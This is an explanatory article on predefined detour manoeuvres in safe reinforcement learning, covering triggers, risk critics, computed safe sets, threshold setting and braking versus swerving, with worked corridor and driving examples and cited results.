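# Detours for reinforcement-learning agents: predefined local manoeuvres that avoid collisions near dangerous states

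## What is a detour, and what parts does the scheme have?

In reinforcement learning, an agent (the program that controls a robot, a vehicle or a simulated body) learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Some errors break the robot or hurt a bystander. One remedy is a detour, a local manoeuvre such as braking to a halt, backing off or driving round the obstacle, which takes over near a dangerous state and hands control back afterwards. A detour is predefined if a designer fixed its rule before the agent began to run. Other detours are learned, or computed by a planner on the spot. The rest of the time, a learned rule called the task policy picks the agent's actions.

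### A corridor with a pit

In a toy example, a robot has to travel right along a corridor two cells wide and ten long, from cell 1 of the lower row to a charging station in cell 10. Cell 6 of the lower row is a pit. The robot moves one cell at a time and comes to rest after each move. From cell 5, the predefined detour is up, right, right, down. It reaches cell 7 in four moves instead of the two that a straight line would take.

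```
cell     1    2    3    4    5    6    7    8    9    10
upper    .    .    .    .    →    →    ↓    .    .    .
lower  start  .    .    .    ↑   PIT   .    .    .   goal
```

Reinforcement learning describes such a task with six notions:

- The state is the agent's situation at step $t$, here the cell the robot stands in: $s_t \in \mathcal{S}$.
- The action is what the agent does next: $a_t \in \mathcal{A} = \{\text{up}, \text{down}, \text{left}, \text{right}\}$.
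- The reward is a single number that scores the action in that state: $r_t = R(s_t, a_t)$. Suppose that an ordinary move earns −1, and that a move into the pit earns −100 and ends the run.
- The policy is the rule that picks the action, sometimes with an element of chance: $a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s_t)$.
- The return adds up the rewards of a run: $G = \sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t r_t$. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.
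- The action-value function is the return to expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on: $Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\,G \mid s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a\,]$.

With $\gamma = 1$, the best attainable $Q$ in cell 5 is −7 for "up" (four moves for the detour and three more to the station) and −100 for "right". The agent would need no detour if it had these two values, but it has neither when learning starts.

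### Why a collision penalty is not enough

The −100 penalty for a collision has no effect on what the robot does until it has fallen in. Most learners begin with more or less random actions, and García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that random exploration can lead to states where the agent damages itself or something else. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, write that model-free algorithms, which learn from experience without a model of how the world responds, typically must experience some violations before they learn to avoid them. One collision is not always enough. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2016) describes the prospect of a self-driving car that has to hit a few pedestrians every so often to remember not to.

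Suppose learning has finished and the agent knows every $Q$ exactly. It may still trade collisions for reward. Give the robot a fifth action, a jump from cell 5 to cell 7 that costs 2 and fails one time in a hundred. The jump is worth

$$0.99 \times (-5) + 0.01 \times (-100) = -5.95,$$

which beats the −7 of going round. The optimal policy therefore jumps, and falls into the pit in one run out of a hundred. A penalty above 205 would make going round the better choice. If the jump failed only one time in a thousand, the penalty would have to exceed 2,005. The right number depends on odds that the designer seldom knows, and on an exchange rate that nobody wants to write down: *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives the example of weighing a pedestrian's life against battery efficiency.

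Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, found a related failure in a simulated robot arm trained to reach past two pillars that it could not observe. With only a collision penalty, the arm learned to pass 9.6 mm from the pillar surface, because the reward favours shorter paths and penalises a pass at one millimetre no more than a pass at one metre. When Hao widened the pillars from a radius of 30 mm to 55 mm, the share of safe runs, those that reached the goal without a collision, fell from 92.5 to 9.5 per cent. A penalty 25 times as large left the clearance at 9.9 mm. One 50 times as large raised it to 17.3 mm, with 18 per cent of runs safe at the widest radius. A different reward term, which penalised the arm for being close to the pillars, gave a clearance of 47.9 mm, with 89.4 per cent of runs safe at that radius. Hao tried only two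 larger penalties, and the task would have been easier for an arm that could observe the pillars, but the result is evidence against the idea that a larger collision penalty is enough.

A very large collision penalty can keep an agent from doing its task. *Trajectory First* (2025) greatly increased the collision penalties for a robot that was supposed to press a button, and under the baseline learning method the robot stopped touching the button at all.

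There is a theoretical reply. Thomas and colleagues prove that in a deterministic world an optimal policy always takes safe actions if every step after a violation costs more than

$$C = \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H^*}} - r_{\max},$$

where $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ bound the ordinary rewards and $H^*$ is the longest delay between the point of no return and the damage. The delay matters because discounting shrinks a punishment that arrives late. *ROSARL* (2023) derives the smallest penalty at which an optimal policy minimises the probability of reaching unsafe states, and estimates it during training. So the trade of collisions for reward is a problem that a designer can reduce, at least where the assumptions hold. But both results describe the optimal policy, which is where learning ends, and the collisions happen on the way there.

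### Trigger, detour and return rule

A detour is a predefined local manoeuvre that avoids collisions near dangerous states, so the reward does not have to determine how the agent responds to danger. The scheme has three parts: a trigger that determines at each step whether the detour takes over, the detour itself, and a return rule that determines when control goes back to the task policy.

```
mode ← TASK
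repeat at every step:
    s ← current state
    a ← action that the task policy proposes in s
    if mode = DETOUR and return_rule(s):   mode ← TASK
    if mode = TASK   and trigger(s, a):    mode ← DETOUR
    if mode = DETOUR:                      a ← detour(s)
    execute a
```

In the corridor, a task policy that always proposes "right" runs uninterrupted through cells 1 to 4. In cell 5 the trigger fires because the proposed move would end in the pit, and the detour supplies the next four actions. Each of these steps is an intervention, meaning that the agent executes the detour's action instead of the task policy's. In cell 7 the return rule ("in the lower row, past the pit") returns control to the task policy. The two tests in the pseudocode are ordered so that the trigger examines the task policy's proposal on the same step that control returns.

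Many published schemes have no separate return rule. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, divide a safety filter into a monitor, a fallback policy and an intervention mechanism, and the usual mechanism is a single comparison that runs afresh at every step:

$$a_t = \begin{cases} a_t^{\text{task}} & \text{if } \Delta(s_t, a_t^{\text{task}}) > \Delta_{\min}, \\ a_t^{\text{detour}} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

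$\Delta$ is the safety margin that the monitor computes for the proposed action. Control goes back as soon as a proposed action passes the test. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) switches control in this way, using a learned estimate of collision risk. *SEVI* (2026) adds a second threshold on the uncertainty of that estimate.

For a detour made of several moves, the single comparison may not be enough, because it keeps no record of the detour in progress. After "up", the robot is in upper cell 5, where no single move can harm it, so a trigger that checks only the next move does not fire. A task policy that favours the lower row would then send the robot back down to cell 5, where the trigger would send it up again, and the cycle would repeat. Wall-following robots have the same problem when they must decide where to leave the wall.

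The literature rarely uses the word "detour". The oldest of these papers, *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* by Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues (2008), uses "backup policy". *RECREG* (2026) uses the same term, and calls the moment of takeover a "shield override". In *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026) also use "backup maneuver", and call the task policy the "nominal policy". Thananjeyan and colleagues use "recovery policy", as does *SEVI*, while Cao and colleagues and *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) use "fallback policy". Engineers who put monitors around controllers they cannot certify use "backup controller" or "safety controller". *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) cites a predefined one, the fixed roll-and-pull manoeuvre of Auto GCAS, a system that keeps aircraft from flying into the ground. *Leave no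 Trace* (2017) uses "reset policy" for a policy that aims to return the agent to its starting states, not merely get it out of danger. García and Fernández classify related work as "teacher advice", where the teacher may be a person or a simple controller.

Methods that share this vocabulary can use the manoeuvre differently. The backup control barrier function, one of the three methods that Kim and colleagues compare, only simulates the backup, to work out which actions leave an escape open. It then executes whichever of those actions is closest to the one the task policy proposed.

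### Safe, critical and supercritical states

"Near a dangerous state" needs a definition, and Hans and colleagues supply one that starts from damage. A transition, meaning one step from a state through an action to the next state, is fatal if its reward is below a safety threshold $\tau$. With $\tau = -50$, only a move into the pit is fatal in the corridor. The states then fall into classes:

- A state is supercritical if no policy, starting from it, can guarantee that a fatal transition will never occur.
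- A state is critical if it is not supercritical but at least one action there may cause a fatal transition or lead to a supercritical state.
- A state is safe if it is neither critical nor supercritical.

Later authors use different terms for the same ideas. Thomas and colleagues call a state "irrecoverable" if no damage has occurred yet but it will, whatever the agent does. *SafeAdapt* (2026) defines a "safety-critical" state as one with at least one unsafe action.

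In these definitions, "may" covers any probability above zero. Suppose the robot's wheels could slip, so that every move had a tiny chance of ending one cell to any side. Enough slips could then take the robot from any cell into the pit, so the entire corridor would be supercritical. For noisy machines the definitions are a limiting case, which is one reason Thananjeyan and colleagues work with a tolerated level of risk instead.

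Supercritical states are treacherous because nothing need have gone wrong yet. Sue, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter*, take a car at 80 km/h. A kilometre from the curb it is safe, and at one metre it will hit the curb even under full braking. The less extreme distances are more instructive. A car that brakes at a steady rate $b$ from speed $v$ needs a distance

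$$d = \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

to stop. At 80 km/h, with $b = 8$ m/s² (roughly what good tyres manage on dry asphalt), that is 31 metres. Now put the car 25 metres from a wall that spans the road. It has touched nothing and its latest reward was an ordinary one, yet no action can save it. At 50 km/h the same car in the same spot would stop within about 12 metres. Grip matters as much as speed: *Value Functions are Control Barrier Functions* (2023) gives the case of a fast car on a slippery surface, and with a tenth of the grip the 31 metres become about 310. Hans and colleagues met the same thing in a simulated gas turbine, where many states with an acceptable reward led inevitably to a fatal transition.

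A trigger that uses only position can therefore fire too late. If the corridor robot had momentum and could reduce its speed by only one cell per step at each step, cell 5 would be critical at one cell per step and supercritical at two, because at the higher speed the robot would brake, roll one cell further and drop into the pit. The task policy's earlier choices also matter. *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026) points out that a vehicle that speeds up now will be going faster when its backup takes over, and will need more road to stop.

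In the plain corridor, where the robot halts after every move, no cell is supercritical. The three cells that border the pit (lower 5, lower 7 and upper 6) are critical, because one wrong move from any of them leads into it. Hans and colleagues call a policy safe if it leads from every critical state to a safe one in finitely many non-fatal transitions and, in safe states, never takes an action that may lead to a critical state. The detour does not meet this strict definition, because it goes from lower 5 to upper 5, which is safe, and then right to upper 6, which is critical. No route past the pit could meet it, because the corridor is two cells wide and every route crosses upper 6.

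Yet with exact moves the robot never falls in. A weaker property, which concerns one particular manoeuvre rather than every possible policy, suits predefined detours better. Kim and colleagues call a state recoverable under a given backup policy if that policy, started there, avoids harm throughout and ends in a region where it can keep the system safe from then on. To make the corridor detour fit this definition, the designer has to specify what the robot does after the fourth move, for instance that it drives on to cell 8 and stops.

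## How does the agent tell that it is near a dangerous state?

Whether a state is dangerous depends on where every available action could lead, which an agent seldom knows during a task. To decide when to start a detour, it has to rely on indirect evidence, such as a distance reading, a learned estimate of risk, or a set of safe states that an engineer computed in advance. Any of these can miss a danger, so that the agent crashes, or cause an unnecessary detour that wastes time.

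### Distance and time to collision

The simplest trigger fires when the nearest obstacle is closer than a fixed distance. It needs a range sensor but no training. A slightly better one fires when the time to collision, which is the distance divided by the closing speed, drops below a limit.

The right limit depends on the brakes and the road. At constant speed $v$, a car covers its stopping distance of $v^2/2b$ metres in $v/2b$ seconds, where $b$ is the braking rate. If the detour is full braking, the trigger must fire while the time to collision is still at least

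$$t_{\min} = \frac{v}{2b}.$$

At 80 km/h on dry asphalt ($b = 8$ m/s²), a car must start braking at least 1.4 seconds before it would hit a stationary obstacle. With a tenth of the grip, it needs 14 seconds. A two-second limit is therefore enough on dry asphalt but far too short on the slippery road, while a 14-second limit would make the car brake on dry asphalt for obstacles 310 metres away. Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) object more generally, in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance*, that most such criteria describe the present instant, and a state that is safe now can turn unsafe during a violent manoeuvre.

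Direction also matters, since a robot close to a wall but moving away from it needs no help. *Closed-loop Real-time Safety Critic as Guardrail in Robotics*, a master's thesis from Chalmers University of Technology (Chen and Nan, 2026), describes a safety module that intervenes only if the speed towards the nearest obstacle exceeds a threshold. For a robot arm that had to carry an object over a wall, Chen and Nan computed this speed from the commanded action. An arm already pressed against the wall has no measurable speed, so a test of its actual motion would have kept the module off while the arm was stuck.

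Distance is a crude but strong signal. *Successful but Unsafe* (2026), a benchmark for robots that follow route instructions in words, compares depth readings with the agents' action scores as predictors of collision. The measure is the probability that a decision before a collision scores higher than a harmless one, so 0.5 is chance. Where the robot had not stalled earlier, depth reached 0.71 to 0.85 and the action scores 0.48 to 0.65. Over all decisions, the measure fell as low as 0.30 for some action scores, which means they carried information with the sign reversed. The sign varied between agents, so a trigger that used only these scores would need separate calibration for every agent. The benchmark's own guard uses depth and movement history. It replaces a vetoed forward command with a collision-free turn on the spot, which is a predefined detour of one move.

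### Classifiers of unsafe states

If no one can write down a rule for recognising danger, a classifier can learn one from examples. Entezami, Sahebdel and Gupta (2024) used this approach with a predefined detour in *A Safe Exploration Strategy for Model-free Task Adaptation in Safety-constrained Grid Environments*. They first let an agent explore a 10-by-10 grid with one moving obstacle, where collisions did no harm, for 4,000 episodes. The agent acted randomly 60 per cent of the time. In episodes that ended in a collision, they labelled a state unsafe if the agent hit the obstacle within the next two steps. They then used these labels to train a support vector machine, which draws a boundary between two classes. Its inputs were the agent's direction, the obstacle's direction and the distance between them.

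In a new grid, the agent starts the detour whenever the classifier detects danger. If the obstacle is approaching, the agent stands still. If the agent is in the obstacle's path, it takes the shortest way out and waits there until the classifier no longer detects danger, so the classifier also determines when the agent returns from the detour. Entezami and colleagues tested this on three random 15-by-15 grids with two learning algorithms, for 2,000 episodes and 20 runs each. The baseline explored without a detour. The figures are percentages of training episodes.

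| Learner | Grid | Collisions, baseline | Collisions, with detour | Goal reached, baseline | Goal reached, with detour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 1 | 28.7 | 6.2 | 67.9 | 86.0 |
| Q-learning | 2 | 14.8 | 3.2 | 84.9 | 96.5 |
| Q-learning | 3 | 12.9 | 4.8 | 87.0 | 95.0 |
| SARSA | 1 | 17.0 | 1.1 | 77.2 | 89.2 |
| SARSA | 2 | 10.1 | 0.9 | 89.5 | 98.7 |
| SARSA | 3 | 9.2 | 2.7 | 90.6 | 97.2 |

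Collisions fell by 63 to 94 per cent, and the agents reached the goal more often. But the comparison is flawed because only the detour could use the "do nothing" action, so the baseline agent could not wait for the obstacle to pass. Some of the improvement may come from that extra action rather than from detecting danger. A baseline with the same action would have shown whether it did.

The classifier labelled 92 per cent of states correctly, but this figure means little by itself. If two states in a hundred are dangerous, a classifier that labels every state safe is right 98 per cent of the time. The F1 score accounts for this by combining the share of alarms that are correct with the share of dangerous states detected. It was 0.83 with data from Q-learning and 0.77 with data from SARSA. Entezami and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier makes false detections and that the method needs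 a training area that behaves like the real one.

*Generalizing from a Few Environments in Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier paper by Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019), tested how well such a classifier works in new environments. The environments were 5-by-5 grids with walls, a goal and one cell of lava, arranged differently each time. The agent received each grid as an array of pixels. A standard deep Q-network, which learns action values with a neural network, performed nearly perfectly on 1,000 training layouts but still walked into the lava on some new ones. Kenton and colleagues then trained a separate classifier on recorded state-action pairs, each labelled by whether catastrophe followed. At test time, the classifier blocked any action whose predicted danger exceeded a threshold. The agent then considered its next-best action, and the episode ended if every action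 was blocked.

With the classifier, catastrophes became rarer but did not disappear. When trained on more than 100 layouts, the agent with the classifier also solved fewer new grids than the agent without it, possibly because the classifier raised too many false alarms. Another weakness is that the labels mark only the action immediately before the damage. A corridor robot with momentum makes the fatal choice a step or two before it falls, so blocking its last action does not prevent the fall.

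The two studies' classifiers probably differed in how well they transferred partly because their inputs were very different. Distance and relative direction mean the same thing in any grid, but a pattern of pixels may not. Chen and Nan's results fit this explanation. Their module also uses the obstacle's direction, the approach speed and the clearance, and it cut the share of episodes with a collision from 70 to 44 per cent in tests with a wall that had been absent from training.

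### The risk critic

A risk critic covers a longer stretch of the future. It is a learned function that estimates the discounted probability of a future collision after a given action. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *SafeRL-Kit*, a benchmark of safe-learning methods for driving, give the equation that Recovery RL uses:

$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s_t, a_t) = c_t + (1 - c_t)\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_{\text{risk}}(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1})\big].$$

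Here $c_t$ is 1 if the step causes a collision and 0 if it does not. In a collision the second term vanishes and the risk is 1. Otherwise the risk is whatever the next step carries, shrunk by the discount factor $\gamma$. Written out over time,

$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s_t, a_t) = \sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma^k \Pr(\text{first collision } k \text{ steps from now}).$$

The trigger fires if $Q_{\text{risk}}$ for the proposed action exceeds a threshold $\varepsilon$. Because $Q_{\text{risk}}$ discounts future collisions, its value is only $\gamma^k$ for a collision that is certain to happen in $k$ steps, so the threshold also limits how far ahead the trigger can respond. With the values in *SafeRL-Kit*, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the trigger can respond to such a collision up to 229 steps in advance. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and the same threshold, the limit is 21 steps.

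The expectation depends on which future actions the critic assumes. For the corridor robot, the task policy always proposes "right", and $\gamma = 0.9$. If the critic assumes that this policy stays in control, "right" scores 1 in cell 5, 0.9 in cell 4, and still 0.66 in cell 1, so the trigger would fire at the start of the run, four moves too early. If the critic assumes instead that the detour will take over in cell 5, "right" scores 0 in cell 4, and the trigger fires only in cell 5. Chen and Nan take the second approach. During online training, their critic's target uses the action that the agent would actually execute next, including interventions. The accuracy of the estimate then depends on how well the detour works.

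The critic must also be trained on examples of danger, which a competent task policy rarely produces, so Chen and Nan added data from random, obstacle-avoiding and deliberately collision-seeking behaviour. Learned estimates can still be wrong. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, in which a car had a speed limit, Recovery RL broke the limit on an average of 187 of the 500 steps in each episode, compared with 5 for a method that trained a single policy with a fixed penalty. Zhang and colleagues think error in $Q_{\text{risk}}$ was probably the main cause. This is plausible, but their comparison does not confirm it because it cannot separate the trigger's errors from those of the learned recovery policy.

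Designers have tried several precautions. Chen and Nan train two critics, use the higher of the two risk estimates, and also intervene if the critics disagree strongly. This disagreement check serves the same purpose as the uncertainty threshold in *SEVI*. *DUGM-R* (2026), a navigation system for mobile robots, keeps the learned risk function fixed while the recovery policy trains, so that the policy's training target does not change.

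A small change in the threshold can have large effects. *CorrectionPlanner* (2026), a planner for self-driving cars, includes a critic that predicts collisions. With a threshold of 0.8, the critic missed about 70 per cent of collisions and gave roughly one second of warning. At 0.7 it caught more than 90 per cent and responded much earlier, but about 80 per cent of the collisions it predicted were false alarms.

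Since a risk critic scores actions as well as states, it can help to choose a safer action. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability*, estimate the short-term risk of every candidate action from recent observations. The controller discards any action with a risk above 0.25 and picks the most valuable of the rest. If none is left, it takes the action with the lowest risk. Its value estimates also become more pessimistic as risk rises: with $Q^+$ and $Q^-$ the highest and lowest values from an ensemble of networks and $\hat\rho$ the predicted risk, it uses

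$$Q^{\text{gate}} = (1 - \hat\rho)\,Q^+ + \hat\rho\,Q^-.$$

In a simulated navigation task, this approach cut the average safety cost from 110 to 37 compared with PPO, a standard learning method without safety constraints, but it also cut the average reward from 11.4 to 5.4. In a second domain, insulin dosing for simulated diabetes patients, the predicted risk and the risk computed afterwards were on the same side of the threshold in 98 per cent of steps. Both used the controller's own risk formula, so this result shows that the controller predicted the formula's output accurately, which is weaker evidence than predicting harm accurately. The risk was above the threshold on nearly half of all steps, which makes the gate part of ordinary control and a poor model for a detour that should run only in emergencies.

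### Computed safe sets

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory, determines what the agent can still prevent, whereas a risk critic estimates what is likely to happen. Jiang and colleagues call a state unsafe if some disturbance would bring the vehicle to harm within a set time, whatever the controller did. This definition is close to that of Hans and colleagues' supercritical set, but more practical because the engineer puts bounds on the disturbances. A very unlikely series of wheel slips therefore no longer makes the whole corridor supercritical.

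The calculation starts from a function $h(x)$ that is positive where the state $x$ already violates a safety limit. It then works backwards in time:

$$V(x) = \max\Big\{h(x),\ \min_{u}\max_{d} V(x')\Big\},$$

where $u$ is the control, $d$ the disturbance and $x'$ the state that follows. If $V(x)$ is positive, the worst disturbance beats the best control. If it is zero or below, a safe way out exists. A trigger can leave the task policy alone well inside the safe set and fire shortly before $V$ reaches zero. For a car that can only brake in front of a wall, the boundary follows the stopping-distance formula.

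Most machines have no such formula, so a solver has to compute $V$ at every point on a grid of states. Jiang and colleagues describe their car with six variables. A grid with 100 points per variable would have $10^{12}$ points, and each further variable would multiply that number by 100. They instead learned an approximation from more than 300 avoidance runs by five professional drivers, which they expanded with mirrored and shifted copies to 4.4 million samples. The training target uses the recorded next state rather than searching for the worst disturbance, so the learned set can reflect only disturbances that occurred in the data.

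Unlike a fixed distance, the learned region changed shape with the car's speed and angle. It stretched along the road as the speed rose from 10 to 15 m/s, and became lopsided when the car stood at an angle to its lane. Jiang and colleagues used the region as a cost during training, not to trigger a manoeuvre at run time, so their results are only indirect evidence about triggers. On a simulated slippery road, policies trained with and without the region all avoided the obstacle over ten random seeds. Without it, 70 per cent of the runs went on to reach the target beyond the obstacle, compared with 90 or 100 per cent with it, depending on how the training method adjusted the weight of the safety cost. In a single comparison on a real car at about 15 m/s, the policy that had reached the target in every simulated run had a peak sideways speed of 0.67 m/s, compared with 1.24 m/s for a planner-based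 baseline.

The agent can use less computation by simulating the predefined detour from the state that its proposed action would lead to, instead of searching for the best possible control. If the simulation ends in a collision, the agent judges that it is near a dangerous state.

### A drop in predicted value

A designer might trigger a detour when the agent's expected return falls, since most learning agents already estimate it, but this estimate combines danger with all other rewards and penalties. If each move earns −1 and falling into the pit earns −100, a robot 150 safe moves from its charging station has a value of −150, which is worse than the value of falling into the pit.

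Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, remove this ambiguity in a theoretical design. Real rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's initial beliefs allow for a disastrous reward of $-L$. After a long run of good rewards, the agent expects more of the same in familiar circumstances. In a new situation it cannot rule out $-L$, so its predicted value falls. When the value reaches −1 or less, a trusted policy, the mentor, takes the next action. If the agent gives probability $p$ to receiving $-L$ from now on, its value is at most

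$$(1-p)\cdot 1 + p\cdot(-L) = 1 - (L+1)\,p,$$

so the mentor takes over once $p$ reaches $2/(L+1)$. With $L = 199$, a one per cent suspicion is enough.

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the expected number of these handovers is at most $\frac{L}{1-\gamma}\ln\frac{1}{w}$, where $w$ is the weight that the agent's initial beliefs give to the true environment. This bound can be large. For $L = 199$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $w = 2^{-100}$, it is about 1.4 million steps. They also prove that, for a large enough $L$, the agent's own policy never causes a given kind of event before a mentor has caused it. Each extra bit needed to describe the event doubles the required $L$, which also doubles the bound on handovers.

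The proof applies to an idealised agent that no computer can run exactly. Ebtekar and Cohen also note that the trigger cannot distinguish harmless novelty from dangerous novelty, so it blocks good outcomes that no mentor could reach, and that the guarantee depends on how safe the mentors themselves are.

### Where to set the threshold

Suppose that a collision costs $C$ and the detour costs $d$, and that the probability of a collision is $p$ if the agent carries on and $q$ if it takes the detour. Carrying on has an expected cost of $pC$, and the detour one of $d + qC$. The detour is cheaper when

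$$p > q + \frac{d}{C}.$$

The corridor detour takes two extra moves, so $d = 2$. With $C = 100$ and $q = 0.01$, the trigger should fire whenever the collision probability is above 0.03.

$C$ is the loss compared with getting past safely. For the jump over the pit, $p = 0.01$ and $q = 0$, so going round is better once $C$ exceeds 200. This matches the penalty of 205 from the action values, since a successful jump still leads to a loss of 5 by the end of the run. A designer who uses a trigger must therefore still choose a penalty for collisions, because the threshold depends on it. As $C$ grows, the threshold approaches $q$, and the agent should take the detour whenever it is less risky.

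Treating $q$ as zero by default would be a mistake. In *CRRL* (2026), a study of simulated driving, adding a recovery module to the baseline raised collisions by 155 to 607 per cent, mostly because of the recovery manoeuvres.

The formula also assumes that the agent must start the detour now or not at all. In cell 4 of the corridor, the robot would end up in the pit if it never stopped following the task policy, but it loses nothing by moving to cell 5 and starting the detour there. If the detour will be just as efficient and safe one step later, $p$ should cover only the risk of taking that step.

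Finally, $p$ has to be a real probability, and a risk critic's output is not quite one because it discounts future collisions. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a 3 per cent chance of a collision 20 steps ahead scores about 0.025, too low to reach a trigger threshold of 0.03. Learned estimates also contain errors. In *CoSel* (2026), a driving system, a predicted risk of 0.35 corresponded to an observed collision frequency of 0.24 on unfamiliar maps, an overestimate. *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* (2026) reports that such mismatches are common in planners that limit collision risk. Overconfident estimates lead to safety violations, and underconfident ones can leave the robot frozen in place.

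Liu and colleagues use a threshold of 0.25, which they set by hand for a score that blends likelihood with severity, so the threshold applies only to that score. If the score measured likelihood alone, the formula with $q = 0$ would imply that four detours are as bad as one collision.

### What false alarms cost

Suppose an agent approaches an obstacle 1,000 times, and 20 of those approaches would end in a collision without a detour. The trigger detects 95 per cent of the dangerous approaches, or 19 of the 20, and fires falsely on 10 per cent of the 980 harmless ones, or 98. Let $d = 2$, $C = 100$ and $q = 0$.

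| Rule | Collisions | Detours | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never detour | 20 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Always detour | 0 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Detour when the trigger fires | 1 | 117 | 334 |

The first two rules incur the same penalty because 2 per cent of approaches are dangerous, which equals $d/C$. The trigger incurs a sixth of that penalty, although 84 per cent of its alarms are false. Catching one more dangerous approach reduces the total penalty by 98, which offsets 49 more false alarms.

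With these penalties, the sensitive setting in *CorrectionPlanner* would do much better than the stricter one. If it catches 18 of the 20 dangers and four in five of its alarms are false, it produces 90 detours and two collisions, for a total penalty of 380. The stricter setting catches about 31 per cent of dangers, so its total penalty would be nearly 1,400 even if it never raised a false alarm.

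In the example, the trigger is worse than having none if each detour incurs a penalty of more than about 16, or if more than about one detour in seven ends in a collision.

### Graded responses

With a single risk threshold, the agent either does nothing about the danger or hands over control completely. Chen and Nan found this when they used Recovery RL as a baseline in the task of carrying an object over a wall. With a threshold of 0.5, only 6 per cent of episodes had a collision, but the arm never completed the task. With a threshold of 0.8, it completed the task in 92 per cent of episodes and collided in 97 per cent, almost the same as the task policy alone, which completed 90 per cent and collided in 94 per cent.

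Their own module leaves a low-risk action alone. At moderate risk, it searches for a similar action with a lower predicted risk and executes it only if the reduction is large enough. A recovery policy takes over if the predicted risk is high, the obstacle is very near and the robot is moving towards it. In the wall task, the module reduced the share of episodes with a collision to 13 per cent, and the robot completed the task in 95 per cent. In the larger of two simulated mazes, the share of episodes with a collision fell from 65 to 41 per cent.

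Both layers reduced collisions in a separate set of maze runs. In the larger maze, small corrections alone cut the collision rate from 63 to 46 per cent, recovery alone cut it to 51, and the two together cut it to 40. In the smaller maze, recovery alone did better than corrections alone. But the threshold does not explain all of the baseline's failure. In the wall task, Chen and Nan's recovery policy completed 95 per cent of episodes even without the small corrections. That policy also uses the distance and direction tests, and it adjusts the task policy's action, whereas the baseline's recovery policy replaces it.

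The module also intervened often, about 27 times in an average episode of 66 steps. All the tests used a simulator that provided exact distances to stationary obstacles, and the wall results come from a single training run.

Chen and Nan also identify a problem with any trigger that keeps learning during use. The agent intervenes in the most dangerous states, and if the intervention works, the record contains a dangerous state with no collision after it. A critic trained on such records may underestimate the danger and trigger the manoeuvre too late. Chen and Nan mix earlier collision data into every update so that the critic does not lose what it learned from collisions, but they did not measure how much this corrects the bias.

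## What makes a predefined detour safe?

Even if a detour starts in time, it is safe only if it avoids collisions and ends where the agent can stay out of danger indefinitely. The best manoeuvre depends on the agent's speed, the shape of the obstacle and the free space around it. Engineers can prove that some machines will stay out of danger after the manoeuvre, but random forces, moving obstacles and inaccurate models can violate the assumptions behind the proofs.

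### Common manoeuvres

Stopping is the usual first choice because it needs free space only straight ahead and most machines are safe at rest. However, other traffic can still hit a car that has stopped in its lane, and driverless cars have had accidents after a fallback took over.

A robot moving forward must stop before it can reverse, so if braking would not prevent a collision with a stationary obstacle ahead, reversing would not either. Reversing is useful after the robot has stopped, when it has to leave a dead end or make room for something approaching. Reversing safely requires a clear path behind the robot, where many robots have fewer sensors.

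Turning away suits slow robots that can turn on the spot, but a fast vehicle needs a lot of room to turn. A vehicle with speed $v$ and sideways acceleration $a$ follows a circle of radius $v^2/a$, and it advances by that radius before it is travelling parallel to a wall in front of it. Braking with deceleration $b$ takes a distance of $v^2/2b$. If the tyres grip equally well in both directions, so that $a = b$, turning away from a wide wall takes twice the distance of stopping.

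A swerve only has to clear the obstacle's nearer edge, so it works well for narrow obstacles. For wider ones, the robot can follow the edge until it has passed the obstacle, as in the corridor. Following the edge takes longest, and the robot stays close to the danger throughout.

### Braking compared with swerving

Suppose a robot reacts after 0.2 s, brakes at 5 m/s² and can accelerate sideways at 4 m/s². A sidestep of 1 m would clear the obstacle. The distances it needs are

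$$d_{\text{brake}} = 0.2\,v + \frac{v^2}{2 \times 5}, \qquad d_{\text{swerve}} = v\left(0.2 + \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 1}{4}}\right) \approx 0.91\,v.$$

| Speed | Braking | Sidestep | Sidestep that ends with no sideways speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s | 2.4 m | 3.6 m | 4.8 m |
| 7.1 m/s | 6.4 m | 6.4 m | 8.5 m |
| 10 m/s | 12.0 m | 9.1 m | 12.0 m |
| 15 m/s | 25.5 m | 13.6 m | 18.0 m |

The sidestep takes 0.7 s at any speed, so its distance grows in proportion to speed, while the braking distance grows with the square of speed. The two distances are equal near 7.1 m/s. The reaction delay does not change this speed because it adds the same distance to both.

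The sidestep formula doesn't account for stopping the sideways motion. After 1 m the robot is still moving sideways at 2.8 m/s, and it needs another metre to stop that motion. If there is a second obstacle or a kerb in that metre, the robot has to accelerate sideways for the first half of the sidestep and slow down for the second. This takes a full second, as the last column assumes, and swerving then beats braking only above 10 m/s.

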